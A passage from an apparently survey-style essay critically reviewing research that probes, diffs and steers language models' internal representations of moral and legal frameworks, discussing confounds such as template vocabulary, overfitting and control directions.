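A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A small neural network did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, still uses this definition of selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real part of speech depends on context, whereas the random task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb. Pure memorisation is the ideal solution to such a task, so the comparison is artificial.

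A control task doesn't show whether a framework probe is only detecting vocabulary, which is a more serious problem. Suppose every utilitarian example in a dataset contains the word "outcomes". A probe that detects only this word will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. Researchers can check for this with a bag-of-words baseline, a similar classifier trained on the word counts of each text. If the counts predict the label as well as the activations do, the probe's success is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

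Researchers can also design a control for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained a second set of probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, so they had detected more than position.

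The same control would work for sentence templates if each template appeared with more than one framework. If each framework has its own template, shuffling labels within a template changes nothing, and no analysis of that data can separate the framework from the template.

### Five frameworks from one dataset

Many moral probes rely on ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset to test whether models know basic moral concepts. Crowdworkers wrote most of the examples and other crowdworkers relabelled them. The researchers discarded examples on which people disagreed, so the dataset contains clear-cut cases rather than dilemmas.

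*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) used the dataset's five parts to look for five ethical frameworks in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. It turned every example into a question with two possible answers, (A) and (B), using one template for each framework.

| Part of ETHICS | What people judged | Question put to the models |
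|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a duty belongs to a role | "Should this scenario occur?" |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved | "Which is preferable?" |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | "Is this scenario just?" |
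| Commonsense | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | "Is this morally acceptable?" |

The tasks test less than the names of the parts suggest. One utilitarian example compares eating a sour apple with eating a laundry pod, which doesn't require weighing one person's welfare against another's. In a deontology example, someone declines to walk a dog because it had a walk 30 minutes ago, and a utilitarian would accept that excuse too. The five parts are different tasks, and none of them applies competing theories to the same case.

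Some of the answers are also predictable from vocabulary alone. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a simple classifier that averaged the meanings of a text's words and ignored their order. It picked the more pleasant event 67.9% of the time and identified clear wrongdoing 62.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder test set that they had filtered to remove such cues, it scored below 50% on both tasks.

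Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each framework at every layer. Each probe predicted the right answers to its own framework's questions. The deontology probe, for example, had to distinguish good excuses from bad ones, rather than deontology from utilitarianism. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best probes reached about 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

The researchers then tested each probe on the other four frameworks. They reasoned that if a model represented only a general distinction between good and bad, every probe should transfer about equally well. But transfer was very uneven. The deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue, while the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice, barely better than guessing. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models represent the frameworks separately but with some overlap. However, 0.67 is a poor result unless the researchers rebalanced the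 virtue data. In the original data, only one trait in five fits its scenario, so a classifier that always output "no" would score 0.80.

### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers are less stable when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. If p(d) and p(u) are the two probes' outputs, they defined confidence as c = 2|p − 0.5| and conflict as

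C = |p(d) − p(u)| × min(c(d), c(u))

If the deontology probe gives 0.9 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and C is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the utilitarianism probe gives 0.5 instead, its confidence is zero and so is C. The researchers selected scenarios with high and low conflict, had each model answer every scenario ten times, and measured how evenly its answers were split between A and B. The correlation between conflict and evenly split answers was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

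A correlation of this size accounts for only about 8% to 13% of the variation in stability. The figure for the whole dataset may be lower, because comparing only the highest and lowest quarters of conflict scores usually inflates a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, only 62 of the 200 selected scenarios gave usable answers.

Disagreement between these probes is also doubtful evidence of a conflict between moral theories. The deontology probe was trained on one question format and the utilitarianism probe on another, so at least one of them is always applied to a format it wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues found that the probes' predictions stayed confident even when they failed on an unfamiliar framework. A high conflict score may therefore just mean that one probe made a confident but wrong prediction.

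### What the later checks found

In further checks after submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues paraphrased the test scenarios without changing their meaning and found that the probes' predictions for the originals and the paraphrases were only weakly correlated. They concluded that the probes depended partly on the wording of the ETHICS templates, which counts heavily against the more ambitious reading of the probes.

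The researchers also steered the models by adding the probes' directions to the activations. Steering changed how often a model chose position A over position B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. This may be because the probe for the utilitarian questions had found a direction for "about to answer A". In those questions, the researchers had randomly assigned the pleasant event to A or B, so the probe learned to predict the letter of the right answer. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model had to produce a letter.

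Xu and colleagues also did not control for the difficulty of the scenarios. A confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and also make the model's answers unstable, without either one causing the other. They say future work should compare scenarios with similar levels of difficulty and uncertainty.

The templates would have been a problem even if all these checks had gone well. Moving from commonsense to justice changes the framework, but it also changes the question, the kind of text being judged and much of the vocabulary. As with the manager's choice between two plans, a single measurement can't separate these effects. A fixed question that appears with only one framework also identifies that framework as reliably as a name would, so the problem remains even though Xu and colleagues left the names out of the prompts to avoid testing whether models follow a label. To isolate the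 effect of the framework, researchers would have to put the same scenarios to the model under every framework, with several wordings of each framework's question, and train and test the probes on different wordings.

Xu and colleagues reply that their finding of uneven transfer holds despite these problems. They argue that probes relying on surface cues would transfer equally well everywhere, and that the same patterns appeared in several families of models. The first argument assumes that surface cues are the same in every part of the dataset, which may not be true. The transfer scores still describe how these probes performed on these prompts.

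Suppose that unpleasant words mark the wrong answer in two parts of a dataset, and that in one of them a certain opening phrase also marks it. A probe trained on the part without the phrase would work on both, but a probe trained on the part with the phrase might rely mostly on it and fail where it is missing. Transfer would then be better in one direction than the other, although neither probe had detected anything ethical. Finding the same pattern in several models doesn't rule this out, because all the models receive the same prompts.

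### Asking about rules or outcomes

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) improved on this design by asking two kinds of question about the same kinds of scenario. One kind asked whether an action was acceptable "given the social rule that ...", and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes for the people involved. The correct answer was "acceptable" for half the questions of each kind, so a probe could not identify the kind of question by detecting the verdict. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction that tracked the kind of question and another that tracked the verdict, with almost no correlation between them.

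This crossed design separates the framework from the verdict, but not from the vocabulary associated with the framework. Shi therefore wrote 32 test items in new wordings and compared the probe with three classifiers that used only the text.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original templates | Accuracy on new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100% | 50.0% |
| Counts including word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
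| Probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |
| Hand-written list of cue words | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe's perfect scores on the original templates are not evidence of moral reasoning, since word counts achieved them too. On new wordings, the word counts fell to chance and the probe scored slightly higher, at 59.4%. That is 19 correct answers out of 32, and random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. The list of cue words did better than the probe. In another test, Shi held out each source of scenarios in turn. The probe scored at least 90% on three of the four sources but only 51.7% on the deontology part of ETHICS, where both kinds of question began with the same words.

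Shi cautions that such a model "has distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Half of the 32 new items had legal subjects. Shi set aside 220 examples from a legal benchmark but reports no results on them, so the study provides little evidence about legal frameworks.

### Matched neutral sentences

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) tried to control the wording from the start. The study looked for the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people treat as morally important: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote sentences that expressed it and paired each with a neutral sentence of matching length, structure and topic. For every concern, probes on at least one layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, distinguished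 the moral sentences from the neutral ones with 100% accuracy. Probes did about as well on a second model.

A second experiment showed that probes trained with the same neutral sentences have more similar directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six properties unrelated to morality, such as tense and grammaticality, and compared their directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was 0.013 when each property had its own matched neutral sentences, but rose to 0.53 when all six shared one pool. The increase came from the contrast with the shared neutral text. The six moral directions, each with its own matched sentences, averaged 0.26, so they share something that the non-moral properties don't.

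This remedy is only partial because a moral sentence needs some words that its neutral partner lacks. The probes were already 94% to 100% accurate at the first layer, where activations probably mostly reflect individual words. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could reflect general emotional charge, and describes a test for this but has not run it. The test sets were also small, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

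The study suggests another explanation for the failed transfer that Xu and colleagues found. Some of Reblitz-Richardson's probes, trained on plain sentences, did little better than chance on short narratives. Yet their directions ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. The weights w had transferred, but the constant b was wrong for the new style of writing, so the probes gave too many texts the same label. A score of 0.51 on justice could likewise come from a misplaced threshold, a problem that comparing matched pairs of texts avoids.

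Even a perfect probe for care or authority would not detect an ethical framework, because a utilitarian and a deontologist can both discuss these concerns. Reblitz-Richardson came closer to studying decisions by using 300 dilemmas that each set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The dilemma directions overlapped modestly, and about equally, with the directions for the two concerns. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the tension without having resolved it. But the models only read the dilemmas, without making a choice. The labels marked each text as a dilemma or as neutral, so the probes were not trained to detect which concern would win.

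### Forty-nine Supreme Court cases

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 looked for legal principles instead of moral ones. The researcher chose 49 landmark US Supreme Court decisions, including *Brown v. Board of Education* and *Roe v. Wade*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how strongly each majority opinion relied on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The researcher then gave several open models, with roughly 3 to 27 billion parameters, the facts of each case and a list of the five principles, and asked how the Court should rule. Each model was tested as a base model and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

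The probes used activations from the end of the prompt to predict the five scores. They found a relationship in most of the instruction-tuned models but in few of the base models. Qwen 2.5 32B was the clearest exception, since probes on its instruction-tuned version did no better than noise.

Fitting a probe to 49 cases risks overfitting. If a layer has 4,000 activations, the probe has 4,000 weights to match 49 scores. A system of 49 equations with 4,000 unknowns almost always has an exact solution, even if the scores are random, so a perfect fit to the 49 cases would not be evidence that the activations encode what the scores measure.

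The researcher took two standard precautions. Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ|w|²

where y is a case's score and the second term penalises large weights. Cross-validation fits the probe on about 39 cases, predicts the other 10, and repeats this until every case has had its turn. This gives an honest test in principle, but a handful of unusual cases can change the result a great deal. A search through many layers for the best score will also turn up some good scores by luck.

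A permutation test checks whether the probes' results could be due to chance. The researcher shuffled the scores among the cases, so that *Roe* might get the scores for a federalism case, and refitted the probes. Repeating this many times shows how well a probe with thousands of weights performs when the scores are unrelated to the activations. In every family except Qwen 2.5 32B, the probes for the instruction-tuned models beat the shuffled versions more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence of a real relationship between the activations and the scores, provided any search for the best layer was repeated for every shuffle.

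The test can't show what the relationship is based on. The facts of a free-expression case often mention newspapers, protests or speeches, and shuffling the scores breaks any link with those words as well as any link with a deeper principle. A model may also recognise a famous case from its facts and recall what the Court said. The researcher found that the most relevant parts of the models mostly attended to tokens other than obvious keywords such as "speech". This counts against simple keyword matching, but not against recognising the case or its general subject. A bag-of-words baseline on the same 49 cases would have been a useful comparison. Claude's scores could also reflect its own associations between principles and subjects.

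The difference between base and instruction-tuned models should be tested directly, because two models that differ only slightly can easily produce one clear result and one unclear result, especially with so few cases. Other work has found moral information in base models. Reblitz-Richardson used only base models, and *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, which covers 13 open models, reports that a shared space for moral endorsement already exists before fine-tuning. The Supreme Court result may partly reflect the prompt. A base model doesn't treat a question as a request for an answer, so it may not gather the relevant information at the last token.

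Steering gave erratic results. The researcher pushed Gemma 2 27B's activations towards a principle along the probe's direction, by a tenth of their usual size. In 25 attempts, the principle newly appeared in 11 opinions but lost prominence in 4. Pushing away from a principle removed it from 5 opinions but made it more prominent in 7. In *Roe*, free expression appeared in the model's opinion under pushes in both directions, and when pushed towards it, the model also wrote that the principle was not directly relevant. Much stronger pushes produced gibberish. If the probe had found the model's own representation of each principle, opposite pushes should have had roughly opposite effects.

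This experiment would provide little evidence about a preference for legal reasoning even if everything had worked. The prompt asked a legal question and listed the principles, and the probes predicted what the Court had relied on, not what determined the model's own ruling.

### A probe for the deciding consideration

To support the claim that a model prefers a framework, a probe would have to predict which consideration decides a case, even when the text doesn't mention law or ethics and is worded unlike anything in the probe's training data. None of the probes described so far does this. The main obstacle is getting the labels, because they have to come from the model's own decisions rather than from a dataset or a court.

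In the heater example, the researcher could run each request as written, again without the evidence of danger, and again without the refund costs. Let H be the share of runs in which the model recommends holding the heaters. Then

safety effect = H(original) − H(danger removed)

cost effect = H(original) − H(refund costs removed)

Suppose the model holds the heaters in 90% of runs on the original request, 20% without the danger and 85% without the refund costs. The safety effect is 0.70 and the cost effect is 0.05, so the decision depends mainly on the danger. If the rates for the two altered requests were swapped, it would depend mainly on the refund costs. Sometimes removing either reason will have little effect because the other is enough by itself, and the researcher should set those cases aside.

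The probe would then predict the difference between the two effects from the activations for the original request. The researcher should record these activations at the end of the prompt, rather than after written reasoning, where Huang and colleagues recorded theirs.

The test cases should come from other subjects, such as staffing or software, and use different vocabulary. Some should pair the language of obligation with a decision based on cost. The probe would have to beat both word counts and a hand-written list of cue words, since such a list beat Shi's probe. The test would also need enough cases to distinguish a modest result from chance. With 32 cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 9 percentage points. With 400, it is 2.5 points, so a score of 59.4% would be clearly better than chance.

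A probe for safety should also score low when a different moral or legal consideration decides the case. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show how easily a probe can fail this requirement. They recorded three models' activations under neutral instructions and under instructions to reason as a Kantian and, separately, as a utilitarian. They then computed a direction from neutral to each framework, in some cases by training a probe. The two directions were nearly the same, with only 5% to 8% of their squared length specific to one framework. The rest mostly reflected the request to apply an ethical framework, whichever one it was. A probe trained to tell utilitarian prompts from neutral ones would therefore probably respond to Kantian prompts too. The remedy is to train and test the probe on cases that the rival consideration decides.

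Shi made the closest existing attempt to predict how a model will reason when the prompt asks about neither rules nor outcomes. On such prompts, Shi compared the model's activations along the rule-or-outcome direction with the style of reasoning it went on to use. The correlation was close to zero (−0.056). The reported p-value of 0.79 implies that Shi used only about 25 prompts, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.35.

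## Comparing a model before and after training, and intervening on it

A probe reads one model at one moment, but the claim about legal and moral texts is that training on them changes a model. To study the change, a tester can keep a copy of the model from before training, give both copies the same text, and subtract one set of activations from the other. For a text x, at a given layer and token, the activation change is

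δ(x) = h(after) − h(before)

The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the old parameters and usually changes them only a little, so each position in the list of activations keeps roughly the same role. The positions would not correspond in this way if the two models had been trained separately from scratch. As in the choice tests, the tester also needs a copy trained on unrelated text for comparison, because any further training changes the activations somewhat.

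### Traces of the training subject

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that stated false facts, for instance about how to bake a cake. The others were trained on bad advice, a word-guessing game or, in one case, lists of numbers that made the model prefer cats. The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences between the two models at each position.

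The average differences revealed the subject of the training even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers converted each average into the words it made most likely, 20% to 80% of the top twenty words at the most informative position were relevant to the subject. The researchers also scaled up an average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. A model trained on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, wrote about high-growth stocks instead. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask fifty questions but did not see the results.

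Minder and colleagues then tested whether the average shift does any work in the model. They ran both copies on the training documents and put the old copy's value back along the direction of the shift. If v is the shift scaled to length 1, the new activation becomes

h(swapped) = h(after) + [v·h(before) − v·h(after)] v

With this change, all three models tested were worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them were better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers interpret the shift as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, for example, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time.

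That explanation suggests weakening the traces by mixing in text about other things. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Adding one piece for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. In one small Llama model, the traces vanished with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

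It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a legal corpus. Minder and colleagues found almost no readable trace when they compared base models with their chat-trained versions, and models adapted to a professional domain fell somewhere in between. A large collection of court opinions would probably fall in between too, because it covers a wide range of subjects in nearly the same genre.

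Mixing web text into the training documents also weakens the traces without fully hiding them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' outputs instead of their activations. For each position in a text, it subtracted the old model's score for every possible next token from the new model's score, then counted which tokens' scores rose most often. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, including two parts web text to one part training documents.

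Comparing a model before and after training can pick up changes that reflect only formatting. For one model trained on false facts about baking and Python code, the method sorted the raised tokens into a group about baking, a group about code, and a third that was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the synthetic documents had headings in capitals. A model trained on court opinions could show a similar change towards "AFFIRMED" and "PLAINTIFF", which would be evidence only that it had learned what an opinion looks like.

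More elaborate tools break activations down into thousands of features and look for those that only the trained model has. A feature might seem new just because the test used new text. To rule this out, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a procedure that adapts the tool first to the old model running on the new data, then to the new model on the old data, and finally to the new model on the new data. The features that appear only in the final stage are the ones that probably come from the fine-tuning. The tool itself can also produce apparent differences between models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known factors, in which one supposed sign of a model difference appeared or disappeared depending on how many features the tool could use and how many factors the data contained. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports few false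 discoveries for a newer version of the tool built for narrow fine-tuning. However, its comparison of methods counts a "false positive" whenever a method finds no feature that passes a causal test, which is closer to a missed discovery.

All these methods are good at recovering what the training text was about, which is different from what the model now prefers. For example, opinions from a court that always ruled for manufacturers would probably leave similar traces in the model to those from a court that always ruled for customers.

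### Splitting the change in a probe's score

The same problem affects a probe used before and after training. Suppose a tester fits a probe for legal considerations to the original model and then applies it, unchanged, to the trained one. Before conversion to a probability, the probe's total for a text is s(x) = w·h(x) + b. Since the new activation is the old one plus δ(x),

s(after) = s(before) + w·δ(x)

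The activation change can be split into its average over all the test texts, m, and a remainder r(x) that differs from text to text and averages zero:

w·δ(x) = w·m + w·r(x)

The term w·m raises or lowers every text's score by the same amount, so it can make the probe score all texts as more legal, including a cake recipe, without changing the differences between their scores.

For an example with two activations instead of thousands, let w = (2, −1). The tester uses two versions of the request about the heaters, one with melted casings in the returns log and one with scratched casings. The original model's total is 1 for melted casings and −1 for scratched ones. In one trained model, the activations have moved by (1, 0) for both versions, which adds 2 to both totals. In another, they have moved by (0.5, 0) for melted casings and (−0.5, 0) for scratched ones, which adds 1 to the first total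 and subtracts 1 from the second.

| | Melted casings | Scratched casings | Average probability | Difference in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 (73%) | −1 (27%) | 50% | 2 |
| After, shared shift only | 3 (95%) | 1 (73%) | 84% | 2 |
| After, case-dependent change only | 2 (88%) | −2 (12%) | 50% | 4 |

A tester who used the average probability would report a large effect for the model with the shared shift and none for the other, even though only the other model now separates the dangerous heaters from the harmless ones more sharply.

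Fitting a new probe to the trained model doesn't solve this. The new probe could cancel a shared shift m by changing its constant from b to b − w·m, with no change in accuracy. It might also have different weights, and the tester would then be comparing two different measurements. Keeping the old probe and subtracting its scores for matched pairs of texts is safer, because the shift adds w·m to both scores and cancels in the difference.

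Even the case-dependent part of the change may reflect the wording of a text rather than the facts of the case. It might be large for texts that contain the word "liability" and small for texts that describe the same danger plainly. The tester therefore needs the crossed materials from the choice tests, which describe both melted and scratched casings in both legal and everyday language. The model has become more sensitive to the danger if the change depends on the damage to the casing in both kinds of language, and more sensitive to vocabulary if the change depends on the language regardless of the damage.

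Shared shifts can change decisions too. Suppose the totals in the table equal the model's log-odds of holding the heaters back. The shared shift would then raise the holding rate for scratched casings from 27% to 73%, so the model would usually keep good heaters in the warehouse. This change looks more like general caution than a greater concern for safety. Later layers also do more than add, so a constant shift in one layer may alter how the next layers respond to the facts. A sharper separation between the two requests, on the other hand, may have no effect if nothing later in the model uses it. Whether either kind of change affects the decision is a causal question, and answering it requires changing the activations.

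### Adding, blocking and erasing

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h(steered) = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model along the direction v, and a negative α pushes it the opposite way. Steering adds the same vector for every text, so it deliberately creates a shift shared by all of them. If steering changes the model's choices, it shows that a shift of this kind can affect them.

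Blocking, which researchers usually call ablation, disables a component of the model. The component might be an attention head, which carries information from one token to another, or a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on a different text. Zero is the crudest choice, because later layers may never normally receive that value.

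Erasure removes one kind of information and leaves the rest. If v has length 1, the formula is

h(erased) = h − (v·h)v

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), v·h is 2, so the erased activation is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is zero. The same is true for every other text after erasure, so texts no longer differ along v. A model usually encodes information about something as broad as legal vocabulary in several directions, so the researcher fits another probe to what remains, erases that direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than chance.

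Erasing vocabulary would be a natural follow-up to the crossed choice test. In the earlier example, the model that had mostly learned wording had a pull towards safety of a = 0.27 and towards the wording of b = 1.12. If the erasure removed only the effect of vocabulary, b would fall to zero, a would stay at 0.27, and the model would choose safety equally often in the matched and swapped tests.

In practice a would probably fall too, because danger and the language of danger tend to occur together and their directions may overlap. If the cosine between the two directions is c, erasing the vocabulary direction leaves 1 − c² of the signal along the danger direction. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%, but a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%, so erasing the vocabulary would also erase most of the value.

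Any intervention also disturbs the model a little, so the researcher has to compare it with a control intervention that should have no particular effect. A random direction is a weak control because the later layers may hardly respond to it. Minder and colleagues instead ran the original model on ordinary chats and used the difference between its activations at two random tokens, a direction the model probably uses for something.

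### Steering between two theories by name

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (May 2026) used blocking and steering to shift three models between utilitarian and deontological reasoning. They first trained probes on every attention head, using the deontology and utilitarianism parts of the ETHICS dataset, and kept the heads whose probes predicted the answers to both. They then chose feed-forward units associated with each theory by how closely a unit's weights matched the model's output direction for the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism".

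The researchers focused on layers where the two theories shared attention heads but had different feed-forward units. To push a model towards utilitarianism, they stopped the shared heads from influencing the units associated only with deontology and left the rest of the layer unchanged. They tested this on 495 summaries of everyday quarrels from Reddit. The model had to say whether the narrator had acted acceptably and give a one-sentence reason beginning "From a", followed by the name of one of the two theories. The main score was the probability of the utilitarian name divided by the combined probability of both names.

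| Model | No intervention | Pushed towards utilitarianism | Pushed towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six pushes worked. In the sixth, Vicuna named utilitarianism less often when pushed towards it than when left alone, a reversal that Yuan and colleagues call a milder response. They also developed a finer control that steers along a pair of directions until the model's activations match a chosen balance between the theories. In Llama, the average score stayed within five percentage points of the target at every setting. Directions taken from prompts that named a theory worked much worse, leaving Llama at about 81% utilitarian when the target was 20%. This fits Xu and Sun's finding that such directions mostly reflect the request to apply some theory or other.

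The researchers picked the units by their connection with the name of a theory and then scored which name the model wrote, so an intervention that only made one word more likely would score very well.

Yuan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that more changed than the name of the theory. They showed people 100 outputs from each of two steered models and asked whether the justification matched the theory named at the start. It did in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna. The steered models therefore mostly gave reasons that fit the theory they had named, as a fluent model would. The annotators did not see the same reasons under the other theory's name, so it is also unclear how many they would have judged to fit either theory.

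The other evidence is better. The researchers asked Llama which principle should generally take priority: never violating rights or duties, or maximising overall welfare even if that violates a right. The options did not name the theories, and the model answered with a single letter. With targets of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% utilitarian, it chose welfare in 88%, 60%, 35% and 13% of runs. So the steering changed how the model responded to the content of the theories, or at least to their usual slogans. But a model can endorse a principle without applying it, as the shipping clerk trained by Baines and colleagues did.

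Every answer on the Reddit cases included a verdict, but the researchers do not report whether steering changed the verdicts. If a model condemns the same people as before but cites a different theory, steering has changed only its rhetoric. A better test would use the case of the untested heaters in a frost and check whether steering towards utilitarianism makes the choice depend more on how many households are freezing.

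### A moral direction and a merely favourable one

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, did measure choices. They told eight open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to act as a person such as Alex, and gave them a short record of something good, bad or morally neutral that Alex did last week. The models then faced an unrelated decision as Alex, for example whether to return all, half or none of €30 that a company had credited by mistake. The researchers recorded the probability of each option and rotated the options' letters so that a bias toward "A" could not affect the result.

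To find a moral direction, they subtracted the average activations for neutral records from those for good deeds. They then added or subtracted this direction, scaled to about a tenth the size of the usual activations, on new prompts with only neutral records. Adding it raised the probability of the most moral option by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. The change was statistically clear in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and sign (adding or subtracting).

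The most useful part of the experiment is its control, a second direction that La Cava and Tagarelli made from events that were favourable but had nothing to do with morality. Good deeds are pleasant to read about, so the moral direction might have represented good news in general. When both directions were applied in the same place with the same strength, the moral direction had a clearly stronger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by as much as 23.4 points, so general pleasantness is unlikely to explain the result. A study of a legal direction could use the same kind of control, perhaps with a direction for formal but non-legal prose.

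The comparison is somewhat biased toward the moral direction. The researchers chose where to intervene in each model by trying many locations on a separate set of prompts, and one criterion was that the moral direction should beat the favourable one. The final test used new prompts, so the moral direction's advantage isn't just luck. But the researchers didn't run the comparison at the favourable direction's own best location, where the gap might have been smaller.

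The researchers also tested the models without changing their activations. They gave the models written records of good deeds and compared their effect with that of written records of favourable, non-moral events. The good deeds had a clearly larger effect on the odds of the moral choice in only two of the eight models. Adding the moral direction to the activations could shift the choices of nearly all the models, but most of them showed no clear sign of a specifically moral response to ordinary text.

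Part of the reason may be that steering can push a model further than text does. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction changed the average choice more than a written good deed did, although the difference was statistically clear in only four. A model can also contain information that has little effect on its choices. In OLMo 2 7B, the moral direction ranked a good deed above its matched neutral record 75% of the time, but the good deeds raised the probability of the moral choice by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. In seven of the eight models, the researchers intervened at a different layer from the one where they could best distinguish good records from neutral ones.

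The direction could stand for "this person is decent" rather than for any consideration that bears on the decision. Alex's conduct last week is no reason for or against returning €30 today, so a model that returns more money after reading about a good deed may just be keeping Alex in character, as a good predictor of stories would.

### Testing what the model relies on

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can influence the output, but it does not show whether the model relies on that direction without steering. The unsteered case is the important one for the claim about legal and moral training, since the hope is that the model will give weight to legal and moral reasons without help.

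Erasing a direction comes closer to answering this. To test for causal use, the tester would erase the direction that represents danger to customers and, as a control, a comparable direction that should not affect the recommendation.

To study the effect of training, the tester has to erase the danger direction from both the original model and the trained one. Suppose erasure lowers the original model's rate of holding the heaters from 60% to 55%, and the trained model's from 80% to 58%. The drop is 5 percentage points before training and 22 after, so the model has come to rely more on the danger direction. If the trained model still held the heaters 79% of the time after erasure, its new caution would probably have come from something else, perhaps a general reluctance to approve sales.

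Erasing a direction removes everything the model represents along it, including what was there before training. A more specific test would replace the trained model's value along that direction with the original model's, as Minder and colleagues did on training documents, which removes only what training changed. If this swap lowered the holding rate from 80% to about 60%, the change along the danger direction would account for most of the new behaviour. The method works only while the original and trained models remain similar. In Gemma 3 1B, one of the three models that Minder and colleagues tested, fine-tuning had altered the activations so much that restoring old values was disruptive along almost any direction.

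## A study that could test the claim

A research group with an open base model and a moderate computing budget could test the claim directly. It would train copies of the model in six ways, give nearly all of them the same assistant training, and measure how much weight each copy gives to danger, duty and law in ordinary work. Most parts of this design have precedents, but none of the training experiments described so far combined them.

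### What a base model already has

Every large base model's pretraining includes a great deal of law and ethics, so the study can't start with a model that has had no exposure to them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of the concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and authority, in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each concern from short invented scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all 35 combinations of model and concern, the direction separated the moral posts from a baseline of ordinary social norms, though in the weakest cases only slightly better than chance. Assistant training changed representations that the base models already had, making care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

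Moral distinctions appear early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through its first 36,000 training steps. By step 1,000, a probe could tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", a distinction that depends only on the verb. Probes could separate subtler pairs, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother and lying to them to humiliate him, only after about 5,000 steps, or roughly 11 billion tokens. If researchers trained a finished base model on legal texts and then found moral distinctions in its activations, that finding alone would not show that the legal texts had any effect, because the distinctions could have been there already.

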